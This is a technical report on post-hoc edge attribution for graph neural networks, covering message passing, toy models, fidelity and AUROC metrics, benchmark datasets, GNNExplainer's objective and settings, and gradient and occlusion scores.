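# Edge attribution for graph neural networks: post-hoc methods and how far they can be trusted

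## Graph neural networks and what an edge score claims

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. A graph consists of nodes, the edges that join them, and usually a list of numbers for each node, called its features. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds; in a citation network, the nodes are documents and the edges are references. Edge attribution is the task of stating how much each edge contributed to a single prediction. A chemist whose model labels a compound mutagenic may want to know which bonds led to that label, and a bank whose model flags an account may want to know which transfers led to the flag. An explainer is a method that answers such questions by giving each edge a numerical score. The meaning of these edge scores depends on how the GNN uses its edges.

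### Message passing

Almost all GNNs in common use work by message passing: in each layer, every node receives a message from each of its neighbours and updates its own state. Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, gave the scheme a general form and fitted at least eight earlier models into it. The notation of Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, splits each layer into two steps. Write $h_v^{(k)}$ for the state of node $v$ after layer $k$, with $h_v^{(0)}$ its input features, and $N(v)$ for its neighbours. Then

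$$a_v^{(k)}=\mathrm{AGGREGATE}\big(\{h_u^{(k-1)}:u\in N(v)\}\big),\qquad h_v^{(k)}=\mathrm{COMBINE}\big(h_v^{(k-1)},a_v^{(k)}\big).$$

After one layer, a node's state reflects the features of its neighbours, and after $K$ layers it reflects the features of every node within $K$ steps.

In node classification, the model assigns a class to each node based on that node's final state. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) does this on the Cora citation network, which has 2,708 documents and 5,429 citation links, using only 20 labelled documents per class for training. In graph classification, the model assigns one class to a whole graph, such as a molecule, so it must sum or average the states of all nodes before classifying, a step called the readout. In both tasks, the classifier produces a raw number for each class, called a logit, and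 converts the logits to probabilities. To explain a node's prediction, an explainer needs to consider only that node's neighbourhood, but a graph's prediction may depend on any edge in the graph.

The main architectures differ in how they aggregate. Suppose a node has six neighbours, of which three are red, one is blue and two are grey. The red neighbours have feature +1, the blue one has −1 and the grey ones have 0. The node itself has feature 0, and its neighbours have no other edges.

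The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling uses a sum that it normalises by degree, the number of edges at a node. Written for one node, its rule is

$$h_v^{(k)}=\sigma\Big(\sum_{u\in N(v)\cup\{v\}}\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_u\,\tilde d_v}}\,W^{(k)}h_u^{(k-1)}\Big).$$

Here $W^{(k)}$ is a matrix of learned weights, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU (which sets negative numbers to zero), and $\tilde d$ is the degree plus one, because each node also sends a message to itself. A message shrinks when its sender or receiver has many edges. In the example, each neighbour's message has weight $1/\sqrt{2\cdot 7}\approx 0.27$, so with $W=1$ the sum is about 0.53.

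The graph isomorphism network (GIN) of Xu and colleagues drops the normalisation:

$$h_v^{(k)}=\mathrm{MLP}^{(k)}\Big((1+\epsilon^{(k)})\,h_v^{(k-1)}+\sum_{u\in N(v)}h_u^{(k-1)}\Big),$$

where MLP is a small ordinary neural network and $\epsilon$ a number, fixed or learned. The sum in the example is 2. Xu and colleagues chose the sum because it keeps counts. A mean gives the same value for three red, one blue and two grey neighbours as for six, two and four, and a maximum registers only that some neighbour is red. With a sum, and enough capacity in the rest of the network, a GNN can tell apart every pair of graphs that the Weisfeiler-Lehman test can, a classical procedure that repeatedly recolours nodes by the colours around them; no network of this message-passing kind can do better. Researchers have since built more discriminating designs, but according to *Graph Neural Networks Applications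 Across Domains* (2026) none has displaced the plain sum in routine use.

Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, let the model learn how much weight each neighbour gets. Their network (GAT) computes a score for each neighbour $j$ of node $i$, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum:

$$e_{ij}=\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(a^{\top}[Wh_i\,\|\,Wh_j]\big),\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{j'\in N(i)}\exp(e_{ij'})},\qquad h_i'=\sigma\Big(\sum_{j\in N(i)}\alpha_{ij}Wh_j\Big).$$

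The symbol $\|$ joins two vectors end to end, $a$ is a learned vector, and LeakyReLU shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. If all six neighbours get the same score, each has weight 1/6 and the sum is 0.33. If each red neighbour gets twice the weight of each non-red neighbour, the sum rises to 5/9, or 0.56.

*How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2021) identifies a restriction in that first formula. When $a$ is split into halves $a_1$ and $a_2$, the score becomes $\mathrm{LeakyReLU}(a_1^{\top}Wh_i+a_2^{\top}Wh_j)$. The first term is the same for all neighbours of $i$, and LeakyReLU and the exponential both preserve order, so the second term alone determines how the neighbours rank. Two nodes with the same neighbours must therefore rank them alike, however different the two nodes are. The paper's remedy, GATv2, moves the learned vector outside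 the nonlinearity: $e_{ij}=a^{\top}\mathrm{LeakyReLU}(W[h_i\,\|\,h_j])$. Brody and colleagues tested both models on a lookup task in which every query node is connected to all key nodes and the model must predict the value of the one key that matches each query. A GAT with one attention head could not fit even the training data at any size they tried, while GATv2 reached 100% accuracy on training and test graphs with up to 100 keys.

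In GIN's sum, a neighbour's message has the same weight whatever other edges the node has. In GCN and GAT, each edge at a node helps to set the weights of the others, so an edge affects the output both through the message it carries and by rescaling the other messages. A grey neighbour in the example sends only zeros, but under GAT it still reduces the weight of the red neighbours' messages.

### One edge, several messages

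Messages have a direction, but most graphs in this literature are undirected, so an edge between $i$ and $j$ is usually treated as two arcs, one in each direction. A model with several layers uses each arc once per layer, though not every use can affect the prediction in question. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Mishne and colleagues, 2025) represents the uses that can with a computation graph. For a node $v$ and a network of $L$ layers, this graph has a copy of each relevant node for each layer, and an arc from $i$ in layer $\ell-1$ to $j$ in layer $\ell$ whenever the input graph has an arc from $i$ to $j$ and $j$ lies within $L-\ell$ steps of $v$.

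As an example, a two-layer GCN might classify node $c$ in the three-node path $a$–$b$–$c$. Apart from the messages that nodes send to themselves, only the message from $b$ to $c$ affects the prediction in the second layer. In the first layer, the messages from $a$ to $b$, from $c$ to $b$ and from $b$ to $c$ all affect it, because the second layer uses the states of both $b$ and $c$. The edge $b$–$c$ therefore occurs three times in the computation graph and the edge $a$–$b$ once. A walk is one route through this graph with one message per layer, such as $a\to b\to c$.

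An explainer can work at either level. On the input graph, an edge score is a function

$$s:E(G)\to\mathbb{R}$$

that assigns a real number to each edge. On the computation graph, the function assigns a number to each message, and anyone who wants one number per edge must then merge several. The choice of how to merge is not innocent: if an arc contributes +1 in the first layer and −1 in the second, adding the two yields 0 and adding their sizes yields 2. Once every edge has its number, the usual next step is to keep the top $k$ edges, or all edges above a threshold. The result is the explanation subgraph.

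This report concerns post-hoc explanation, which explains a trained model without changing it. The alternative is to build the explanation into the model. In the typical design, according to *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023), one module picks a subgraph, a second predicts from that subgraph alone, and the two are trained together. The survey notes that such models often lose accuracy in exchange for interpretability, and that post-hoc methods may pick out features that correlate only spuriously with the task. Attention can fit either category. *GNN Explainers 2.0* (Khan, Ke and colleagues) lists graph attention networks (GATs) among the built-in kind, because the attention weights are part of the prediction, but reading those weights as edge scores after training is a post-hoc use.

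### Two toy models

Two very small models show how much room the definition of an edge score leaves. Both make predictions that anyone can check by hand.

Toy A is the plain sum over the six coloured neighbours above, with no other layer and no nonlinearity. Its logit for the class "more red than blue" is $3-1+0=2$. He, Mishne and colleagues trained this kind of model, a one-layer linear sum, to decide whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. They took the experiment from Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer's *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). Each of their graphs had 2,000 nodes, with ten red, ten blue and the rest grey.

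In Toy A, each red edge adds 1 to the logit, the blue edge subtracts 1, and the grey edges have no effect, regardless of the order in which edges are removed. People can still disagree about which edges to show. Someone looking for the edges that support "more red" will want the three red ones, while someone looking for the edges the model used will also want the blue one, since the logit would be 3 without it. If only the class matters and not the size of the logit, a single red edge is enough, because it gives a positive logit of 1 on its own. Reversing the decision requires removing all three red edges.

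Toy B outputs $\min(1,r)$, where $r is the number of red neighbours a node has. A GIN layer can compute this exactly, since $\min(1,r)=\mathrm{ReLU}(r)-\mathrm{ReLU}(r-1)$. The node in this example has two red neighbours, so the output is 1. Removing only one of the edges to them leaves the output at 1, while removing both lowers it to 0.

When either of two edges is enough to produce an output of 1, their scores depend on what is measured. If the score is the effect of removing one edge alone, both edges score 0, and the output is not attributed to either. If the score is the effect of an edge by itself, both score 1, and the total is twice the output. Giving each edge 0.5 makes the scores add up to the output and treats the edges equally, but 0.5 is not the effect of removing either one. The explanation subgraph also depends on the question. Either edge alone is a smallest set that produces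 the output, with no reason to prefer one over the other, while the smallest set whose removal destroys the output contains both edges. Someone asking what is sufficient and someone asking what is necessary will therefore give different, correct answers about the same model.

### Tests of edge scores

An explanation is faithful if its scores reflect what the model computes, and plausible if they match the edges that people regard as the right reason for the prediction. A faithful explanation will be implausible whenever the model is right for a bad reason. For example, a network might learn to recognise mutagenic compounds by a harmless fragment that often accompanies the harmful group. A faithful explanation would then give high scores to the fragment's edges, and a chemist would find it implausible.

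The common tests of faithfulness change the graph and run the model again. Let $f(G)$ be the model's output for the class it originally predicted, $S$ the explanation subgraph, $G\setminus S$ the graph without the edges of $S$, and $G_S$ the graph with only those edges. The deletion test and the keep-only test are

$$\mathrm{Fid}^{+}(S)=f(G)-f(G\setminus S),\qquad \mathrm{Fid}^{-}(S)=f(G)-f(G_S),$$

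averaged over many predictions. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) ties the deletion test to necessity and the keep-only test to sufficiency; its title points to a complication, since removal can mean deleting the edge and recomputing degrees and attention, or only silencing its message. A large drop is good in the deletion test and a small change is good in the keep-only test. Sparsity accompanies both:

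$$\mathrm{Sparsity}(S)=1-\frac{|S|}{|E|},$$

the share of edges that the explanation leaves out. For the toy models the values are as follows, with logits as the output of Toy A.

| Explanation subgraph | Fid+ | Fid− | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy A, three red edges | 3 | −1 | 0.50 |
| Toy A, red and blue edges | 2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Toy A, one red edge | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Toy B, one edge | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
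| Toy B, both edges | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |

In Toy A, the red edges alone score best on the deletion test. On the keep-only test, red and blue together score best if one counts the size of the change, but red alone scores best under the signed rule of *FlowX* (2022), where lower is better and −1 beats 0. In Toy B, the keep-only test gives one edge the same score as both, while the deletion test gives one edge 0. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes the characterisation score, which combines the two tests as the harmonic mean of $\mathrm{Fid}^{+}$ and $1-\mathrm{Fid}^{-}$. In Toy B it is 0 for one edge and 1 for both. It ranks both edges higher only because the formula requires an explanation to be necessary as well as sufficient, which is the point on which people disagreed.

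An edge score also depends on the scale of the output. Deleting the red edges of Toy A lowers the logit from 2 to −1 and the probability from 0.88 to 0.27. A model with larger logits could show a larger drop for the same evidence. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) accepts comparisons of logits within one fixed model but calls them unreliable across models, partly for this reason.

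Published "fidelity" scores need careful reading because papers have used the term, without a sign, for both tests. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (Bajaj, Chu and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the loss of confidence after the explanation is removed, so a high value is good. In the survey by Kakkad and colleagues, it compares the prediction on the explanation with the prediction on the full graph, and a low value is good. That survey also lists versions that count only changes of class. The probability of sufficiency is the percentage of graphs whose explanation alone yields the original prediction, and the probability of necessity is the percentage whose prediction changes when the explanation is removed.

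Larger explanations tend to do better on both fidelity tests, so *FlowX* compares methods only at similar sparsity. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks: An Experimental Survey* (2022) points out that even this is not always fair, because removing half the edges may not affect the prediction for a node with a large neighbourhood but may overturn it for a node with a small one. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* leaves sparsity out, arguing that it rewards short explanations even when they omit something the prediction depends on.

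Plausibility requires an answer key. In synthetic data the makers of the dataset supply one: they build certain edges into the graph, let those edges determine the label, and treat them as the correct explanation. The measure for such planted edges is usually AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. With $P$ the planted edges and $Q$ the others,

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{|P|\,|Q|}\sum_{p\in P}\sum_{q\in Q}\Big(\mathbf{1}[s(p)>s(q)]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[s(p)=s(q)]\Big),$$

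which is the probability that a randomly chosen planted edge scores above a randomly chosen other edge, with ties counting half. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The measure uses only the order of the scores, and it is only as good as the key. Give Toy A the scores +1, −1 and 0. If the key consists of the red edges, the AUROC is 1. If it consists of the red and blue edges, the blue edge loses to both grey ones and the AUROC drops to 0.75, with no change in the model or the scores; take absolute values, and it is 1 again.

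AUROC values below 0.5 occur in practice and mean that a method systematically ranks the right answer low. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) measured AUROC for node scores in GIN models on two synthetic regression tasks. Integrated Gradients, a gradient method, had an AUROC of 0.88 on the first task and 0.22 on the second. GNNExplainer, which learns a mask, had 0.94 and 0.72.

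### The recurring datasets

Four kinds of test data are common. BA-Shapes is a single large graph for node classification. Its base is a Barabási-Albert graph, a random graph that grows by attaching new nodes preferentially to well-connected ones, and many five-node "houses" are attached to this base. The model has to classify each node as part of the base or as the top, middle or bottom of a house, and the edges of the houses are the planted ones. BA-2Motifs is for graph classification. Each graph has a Barabási-Albert base with either one house or one five-node cycle, and the class depends on which of the two it has.

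The Infection task is to predict how far a node is from the nearest infected node along directed edges. He, Mishne and colleagues used random graphs of 1,000 nodes, 50 of them infected, with classes from 0 (already infected) to 5 (five or more steps away). The correct explanation is the shortest path, and they explained only nodes with a single shortest path, which avoids the ambiguity of Toy B, where two routes are equally good explanations.

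The molecular datasets, Mutag and Mutagenicity, label compounds by whether they cause mutations. Chemists know that NH₂ and NO₂ groups can cause mutations, so evaluators treat the bonds in those groups as the correct answer. Because these are real molecules rather than graphs with planted edges, this assumes that the model learned what chemists know. Planted edges require a milder form of the same assumption, since a model can predict the right label without relying on them.

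### Families of methods

The access an explainer needs to the model limits where people can use it. Some methods only feed altered graphs to the model and read the outputs, so they work even when users can only query the model. Others need gradients, the derivatives of the output with respect to edge weights, or the model's learned weights. Papers do not always classify methods by access in the same way. Khan and colleagues class GNNExplainer as a black-box method that needs no internals, but it trains its mask by gradient descent through the network, so the table lists it under gradients. Some methods return walks or sets of nodes instead of edge scores, so anyone comparing them with the others has to convert their results first.

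| Family, with examples | Needs from the model | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Mask learned for one prediction (GNNExplainer) | Gradients | A weight between 0 and 1 per edge |
| Edge gradients, Integrated Gradients | Gradients | A signed score per edge |
| Removal of single edges (occlusion) | Outputs only | A signed score per edge |
| Walk decomposition (GNN-LRP) | Weights and states of all layers | A signed score per walk |
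| Attention weights (GAT, GATv2) | Attention weights | A positive weight per arc and layer |
| Mask predicted by a second network (PGExplainer, GraphMask) | Node states, and gradients while the second network trains | A weight per edge; for GraphMask, per edge and layer |
| Shapley values with a search (SubgraphX) | Outputs only | A connected set of nodes and the edges among them |
| Smallest deletion (CF-GNNExplainer) | Gradients | A set of edges whose removal changes the predicted class |

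## GNNExplainer: a mask learned for one prediction

GNNExplainer gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1, then adjusts the weights by gradient descent to find values that preserve the model's prediction while giving most edges low weights. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) presented the method as the first general explainer for graph networks. It works with any message-passing model on node classification, graph classification and link prediction, and several later explainers use its objective.

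### From mutual information to a soft mask

Let $G$ be the part of the input graph that can affect the prediction, $X$ its node features and $A$ its adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for every edge and a 0 elsewhere. The trained model $\Phi$ turns these into a probability $P_\Phi(Y\mid G,X)$ for each class. GNNExplainer looks for a subgraph $G_S$ of limited size, with features $X_S$, that has the highest mutual information with the prediction:

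$$\max_{G_S}\; MI\big(Y,(G_S,X_S)\big)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid G=G_S,\,X=X_S).$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when one class has probability 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely. The first term depends only on the trained model, so no choice of subgraph changes it. Maximising the difference therefore means minimising the second term, the conditional entropy:

$$H(Y\mid G_S,X_S)=-\sum_{c}P_\Phi(c\mid G_S,X_S)\,\log P_\Phi(c\mid G_S,X_S).$$

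In Toy A, the model gives "more red than blue" a probability of 0.88 on the full graph, with an entropy of 0.37 (using natural logarithms). On the three red edges alone, the probability is 0.95 and the entropy is 0.19, so the best subgraph makes the model more certain than the full graph does. Low entropy does not guarantee that a subgraph preserves the original prediction, because entropy is also low when the model is confident in a different class.

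Searching all subgraphs is impossible except in tiny cases. Six edges have 64 subsets, and 100 edges have more than $10^{30}$. Ying and colleagues therefore let each edge be partly present. They treat the subgraph as random, with each edge present independently with its own probability, and aim to minimise the expected entropy. They then replace the average over many random graphs with a single evaluation on the average graph, whose edge weights are those probabilities:

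$$\mathbb{E}_{G_S}\big[H(Y\mid G_S)\big]\;\longrightarrow\;H\big(Y\mid \mathbb{E}[G_S]\big).$$

Ying and colleagues justify this step with Jensen's inequality, assuming that the entropy is a convex function of the graph, though they acknowledge that the assumption fails for neural networks. Even for a convex function, the replacement is a lower bound, not the upper bound they state, because the value at the average is at most the average of the values. Making it small therefore doesn't guarantee that the original quantity is small. Toy B shows how the value at the average can differ from the average of the values. If both of its edges have weight 0.5, the average graph delivers $0.5+0.5=1$ and the output is 1. Those weights describe four equally likely subgraphs, one of which has neither edge and an output of 0, so the expected output is only 0.75. The support for the relaxation is empirical.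 Ying and colleagues report that, with suitable penalties, it often led to good explanations.

The version that they actually optimise replaces entropy with cross-entropy, which refers to one particular class $\hat y$:

$$\min_{M}\;-\log P_\Phi\big(Y=\hat y\mid G=A\odot\sigma(M),\,X\big).$$

$M$ is a matrix of unrestricted real numbers, the sigmoid $\sigma$ maps each one to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The score of edge $(i,j)$ is $\omega_{ij}=\sigma(M_{ij})$. To explain a prediction, we set $\hat y$ to the class the model predicted. If we choose another class, we can use the same procedure to look for what would lead the model to that class. This removes the blind spot, but little of the information theory remains, since the method now simply maximises the probability of one class on a weighted graph.

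### Penalties and the optimisation loop

Cross-entropy alone gives no reason to drop an edge that has no effect. Implementations therefore add two penalties, which He, Mishne and colleagues write as

$$\min_{\Omega}\;\mathrm{CE}(\Omega)+\alpha\sum_{(i,j)\in E}\omega_{ij}+\beta H(\Omega),$$

$$H(\Omega)=-\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(i,j)\in E}\big[\omega_{ij}\log\omega_{ij}+(1-\omega_{ij})\log(1-\omega_{ij})\big].$$

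The size penalty pushes every weight down with the same force $\alpha$. The entropy penalty is zero for weights of 0 or 1 and highest at 0.5. It pushes weights above 0.5 toward 1 and those below it toward 0, and exerts no force at exactly 0.5. Since the weights start near 0.5, the cross-entropy and the size penalty usually determine which way each weight moves, and the entropy penalty speeds up the movement. Ying and colleagues used $\alpha=0.005$ throughout and added a penalty based on the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the edges and node degrees.

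The full method also learns a mask over node features. Because a value of zero can itself be informative, the method replaces masked features with values sampled from the data instead of setting them to zero. It doesn't sample replacements for masked edges, and an edge weight of 0 stands for a missing edge.

PyTorch Geometric (PyG), a software library for GNNs, contains an implementation that many people use. The loop in PyG's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.gnn_explainer* runs as follows:

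1. Give each arc a random parameter $M_{ij}$ near 0, so that its weight starts near 0.5.
2. Run the trained model with each arc's message scaled by its weight. The model's own parameters stay fixed.
3. Compute the cross-entropy for the class to be explained and add the penalties.
4. Compute the derivative of this loss with respect to every $M_{ij}$, and let Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, update the parameters.
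5. After the first pass only, pick out the arcs whose derivative was exactly zero. The program treats them as uninvolved, exempts them from the penalties and gives them a final score of 0.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for 100 passes in total by default, and return the weights.

GNNExplainer applies the same weight to an arc in every layer of the network, so the user doesn't have to combine scores across layers. An undirected edge still gets two scores, one per arc, which the user must combine.

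Ying and colleagues turned the weights into an explanation subgraph by using the highest threshold that left a subgraph of at least a chosen size. They then kept only the connected piece containing the node being explained or, when explaining a whole graph, the largest connected piece. They set the size to match the correct subgraph planted in the synthetic data, and to 10 for real data. A user who doesn't know the correct subgraph has to choose the size without that information.

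### What the mask does on the toy models

At the start, every edge in Toy A has weight 0.5, so the logit is 1 and the probability is 0.73. Raising a red weight lowers the cross-entropy at a rate of 0.27, raising the blue weight increases it at the same rate, and changing a grey weight has no effect. He, Mishne and colleagues explained their trained version of this model with a size penalty of $\alpha=0.001$ and no entropy penalty. The total derivatives are then −0.268 for a red edge, +0.270 for the blue edge and +0.001 for a grey edge. Descent moves each weight against its derivative, so the red weights rise to 1 and the blue and grey weights fall to 0. Adam rescales each derivative by its recent size, so a grey weight falls about as fast as the blue one despite its much smaller derivative.

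The final scores are 1 for each of the three red edges and 0 for each of the other three, which matches what He, Mishne and colleagues observed. The red edges score 1 because they support the prediction, but the mask doesn't show that the blue edge counted against it. In the earlier bank example, a transfer that made an account look less suspicious would appear the same as one with no influence.

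The size penalty erases the difference between the grey and blue edges. Without it, the grey edges would stay near 0.5, between the red and the blue. (PyG would still set them to 0 if their derivative were exactly zero, as it is in Toy A, but this is rare in a trained model.) For two-class problems, He, Mishne and colleagues propose running the method again with the opposite class as the target. The second mask keeps only the blue edge, and subtracting it from the first gives the correct signed scores for Toy A: +1 for red, −1 for blue and 0 for grey. They also prove that, under certain conditions, each weight follows the sign of that edge's gradient.

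Their proof considers one edge at a time, so it doesn't settle what happens in Toy B, where each edge matters only if the other is missing. If we treat the output as a probability, the cross-entropy is $-\log\min(1,\omega_1+\omega_2)$. The following comparison of four masks uses PyG's default penalties, $\alpha=0.005$ and $\beta=1$.

| Weights of the two edges | Cross-entropy | Size penalty | Entropy penalty | Total |
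|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.693 | 0.698 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 |

All four masks preserve the output perfectly. The penalties rule out the half-and-half mask but leave the two single-edge masks exactly tied, so which one the method reports depends on the random starting weights. If both weights start above about 0.503, the entropy penalty outweighs the size penalty and pushes both to 1, where they stay, giving the mask in the last row. A person running the method could therefore see the first edge, the second or both. The review *Knowledge Graphs for drug repurposing* identifies this kind of variation between runs as a key issue with GNNExplainer.

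### The experiments of 2019

Ying and colleagues tested the method on four synthetic node-classification datasets. BA-Shapes had 80 house-shaped subgraphs attached to a 300-node base graph, with random edges added as noise. BA-Community joined two such graphs and added node features, and the model had to identify a node's community as well as its role. Tree-Cycles attached 80 six-node cycles to a binary tree, and Tree-Grid attached 80 three-by-three grids. The trained GNNs reached at least 95% accuracy on these tasks.

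Ying and colleagues compared GNNExplainer with two baselines. The first took the gradient of the loss with respect to the adjacency matrix. The second averaged the attention weights of a GAT over its layers. This required training a separate network, so its scores described a different model from the one the other two methods explained. They measured how accurately each method's edge scores predicted which edges were planted. GNNExplainer was 17.1% more accurate than the baselines on average, and up to 43.0% more accurate on Tree-Grid, the hardest dataset.

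These gains made the method the standard point of comparison, but He, Mishne and colleagues describe the results of later comparisons as mixed. They report that plain gradients are a consistently strong baseline and often beat more elaborate methods.

The paper's other evidence consists of pictures. For a molecule from a set of 4,337 compounds, GNNExplainer highlighted a carbon ring together with NH₂ and NO₂ groups, and Ying and colleagues counted all of these as correct. In *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) pointed out that carbon rings are common in both mutagenic and non-mutagenic compounds. In their own example, GNNExplainer returned carbon rings and only part of an NO₂ group, which they counted as a failure. The two groups judged the rings by chemistry and reached opposite conclusions. Neither judgment establishes whether the model used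 the ring, which it might do even if the ring does not separate the classes.

The second real dataset had 2,000 Reddit threads, with users as nodes and replies as edges, and the model classified each thread as question-and-answer or general discussion. In the question-and-answer threads, the highlighted subgraphs had two or three central users connected to many others, which fits a few experts answering many people. In the discussions, the subgraphs looked like trees. Both patterns are believable, but the dataset has no known correct explanations to check them against.

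### Current settings and how far they move the mask

The PyG 2.5 source sets 100 passes, a learning rate of 0.01, a size weight of 0.005 and an entropy weight of 1. PyG 2.7 extended the method to graphs with several types of node and edge, and the PyG 2.8 release notes list no change to it. PyG's tutorial, *Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, uses 200 passes. It lets the user cut the mask down by keeping the top $k$ scores or applying a fixed threshold. The user also chooses between explaining the model's prediction and explaining the "phenomenon" in the data, a choice much like that of the target class in the original paper.

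The number of steps and the learning rate limit how much the mask weights can change. Adam changes a parameter by about the learning rate per step, so 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 move $M_{ij}$ by about 1. If $M_{ij}$ starts at 0, the weight $\sigma(M_{ij})$ reaches only about 0.73.

| Settings | Passes | Learning rate | Approximate range of weights, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues, as stated in the paper | 100–300 | 0.001 | 0.43 to 0.57 at most |
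| PyG default | 100 | 0.01 | 0.27 to 0.73 |
| PyG tutorial | 200 | 0.01 | 0.12 to 0.88 |

These ranges are estimates, and a run can overshoot them somewhat when its gradients grow. They explain why He, Mishne and colleagues raised the learning rate to 0.5 for the red-and-blue test, to make sure the mask converged. With the default settings, an edge's weight may still be rising when the run stops, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that the edge is 70% important.

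### Limits that follow from the design

GNNExplainer runs a separate optimisation for each prediction, so explaining all 400 house nodes in BA-Shapes with PyG's defaults takes 40,000 forward and backward passes through the model. This is manageable when only a small neighbourhood matters, and the neighbourhoods in the original experiments had fewer than 100 nodes. But *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology*, a review of methods for drug discovery, describes the computation as prohibitive for pharmaceutical knowledge graphs. Luo and colleagues reported that their alternative, which trains one network to produce all the masks, explained new cases up to 108 times faster.

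One criticism in the same review is that GNNExplainer can select edges that make no biological sense. Such an explanation is implausible, but it may still be faithful to the model.

A more basic difficulty is that the penalty weights help determine how many edges count as the explanation. Suppose that every weight in Toy A has reached 0 or 1. With three, two, one or no red edges, the cross-entropy is 0.049, 0.127, 0.313 or 0.693. The third red edge lowers the cross-entropy by 0.078, so the best mask includes it only if $\alpha$ is below that. At $\alpha=0.005$ the best mask has all three red edges, at 0.1 it has two, and at 0.2 only one. The scale of the model's logits has a similar effect. If every logit were ten times larger, one red edge would bring the cross-entropy close to zero, and the best mask at the default setting would contain only that edge, although the edges' relative contributions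 to the logits would be unchanged.

The balance between the penalties also depends on the size of the graph, because PyG sums the size penalty over the edges but averages the entropy penalty. In a graph with ten times as many edges, the size penalty on each edge is just as strong, but the entropy penalty is only a tenth as strong. The documentation recommends adjusting the size weight to the average node degree, especially if that degree is higher than in the original datasets, but gives no rule for the adjustment.

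Soft masks raise a further problem. During training, an edge in an unweighted graph was either there or not. The explainer evaluates the model on graphs full of half-present edges, which are out-of-distribution graphs, meaning that they are unlike anything the model was trained on. Nothing in training determined how the model should behave on them. For example, a GIN layer can compute

$$g(r)=\mathrm{ReLU}(r)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(r-\tfrac12),$$

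where $r$ is again the number of red neighbours. For a node with one red neighbour, $g$ is 0 with the edge and 0 without it, so the edge has no effect in any real graph. At a weight of 0.5, however, $g$ is 0.5. An explainer trying to raise the output would settle on that weight and report an edge of medium importance.

He, Mishne and colleagues measured how often this can happen in trained models. They lowered edge weights from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05 and recorded whether the gradient changed sign, meaning that the output rises over part of the range and falls over another. The sign changed for only a small percentage of edges in node classification, but for almost all edges in graph classification. The entropy penalty is meant to push weights out of the middle range, but with PyG's defaults the run usually ends before they have moved far. Thresholding then creates a different graph from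 the one the method optimised. If Toy B ends with both weights at 0.5, the weighted graph has an output of 1, but a threshold of 0.6 removes both edges and the output falls to 0.

GNNExplainer also does not guarantee a connected explanation. An edge that is completely cut off from a node cannot influence its prediction, so Ying and colleagues argue that explanations of single nodes tend to be connected. But a soft mask rarely cuts an edge off completely. In the path $a$–$b$–$c$ from the previous section, the edge $a$–$b$ might score 0.70 and $b$–$c$ 0.65 when the model classifies $c$. The top-scoring edge is then $a$–$b$, which cannot carry a message to $c$ on its own. The argument does not apply to graph classification, as Ying and colleagues acknowledge, because the readout collects the states of all nodes, connected or not. The subgraphs in the original paper were connected because they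 kept only one connected piece of each.

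## Edge gradients and the removal of single edges

GNNExplainer needs many passes through the model because it adjusts the edge weights in small steps, following a derivative. Computing that derivative takes only one pass, and the derivative can itself serve as an edge score. Another simple method removes each edge in turn and records how much the output changes. Both methods come from earlier work on other kinds of neural network. They are common baselines for newer explainers, as is integrated gradients, which averages derivatives over many versions of the graph.

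### Three ways to measure an edge's effect

Let $f(\omega)$ be the model's logit for the predicted class when each edge $e$ has weight $\omega_e$. Weights of 1 give the original graph, and weights of 0 give a graph without edges. The edge gradient is the slope of this function at the original graph:

$$\mathrm{Grad}(e)=\frac{\partial f}{\partial \omega_e}\Big|_{\omega=(1,\dots,1)}.$$

Single removal, often called occlusion, compares the output with and without the edge:

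$$\mathrm{Occ}(e)=f(G)-f(G\setminus e).$$

This is the deletion test applied to one edge. Integrated gradients average the slope while the weights of all edges rise together from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{IG}(e)=\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial\omega_e}(\alpha,\dots,\alpha)\,d\alpha.$$

If setting an edge's weight to 0 has the same effect as deleting the edge, the single-removal score is also an average slope, taken as that edge's weight rises from 0 to 1 while all the others stay at 1. The three methods therefore measure slopes of the same function at different edge weights. In a GCN or GAT, deleting an edge also rescales the messages on other edges, so the scores depend on where in the layer the weight is applied. This choice also affects the removal tests discussed later.

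Integrated gradients have a property called completeness, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the output on the full graph and the output without edges:

$$\sum_{e}\mathrm{IG}(e)=f(1,\dots,1)-f(0,\dots,0).$$

This follows from the chain rule. As all the weights rise together, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum of the edge derivatives, and integrating that rate gives the total change. The scores from gradients and single-edge removals are not guaranteed to add up to that change.

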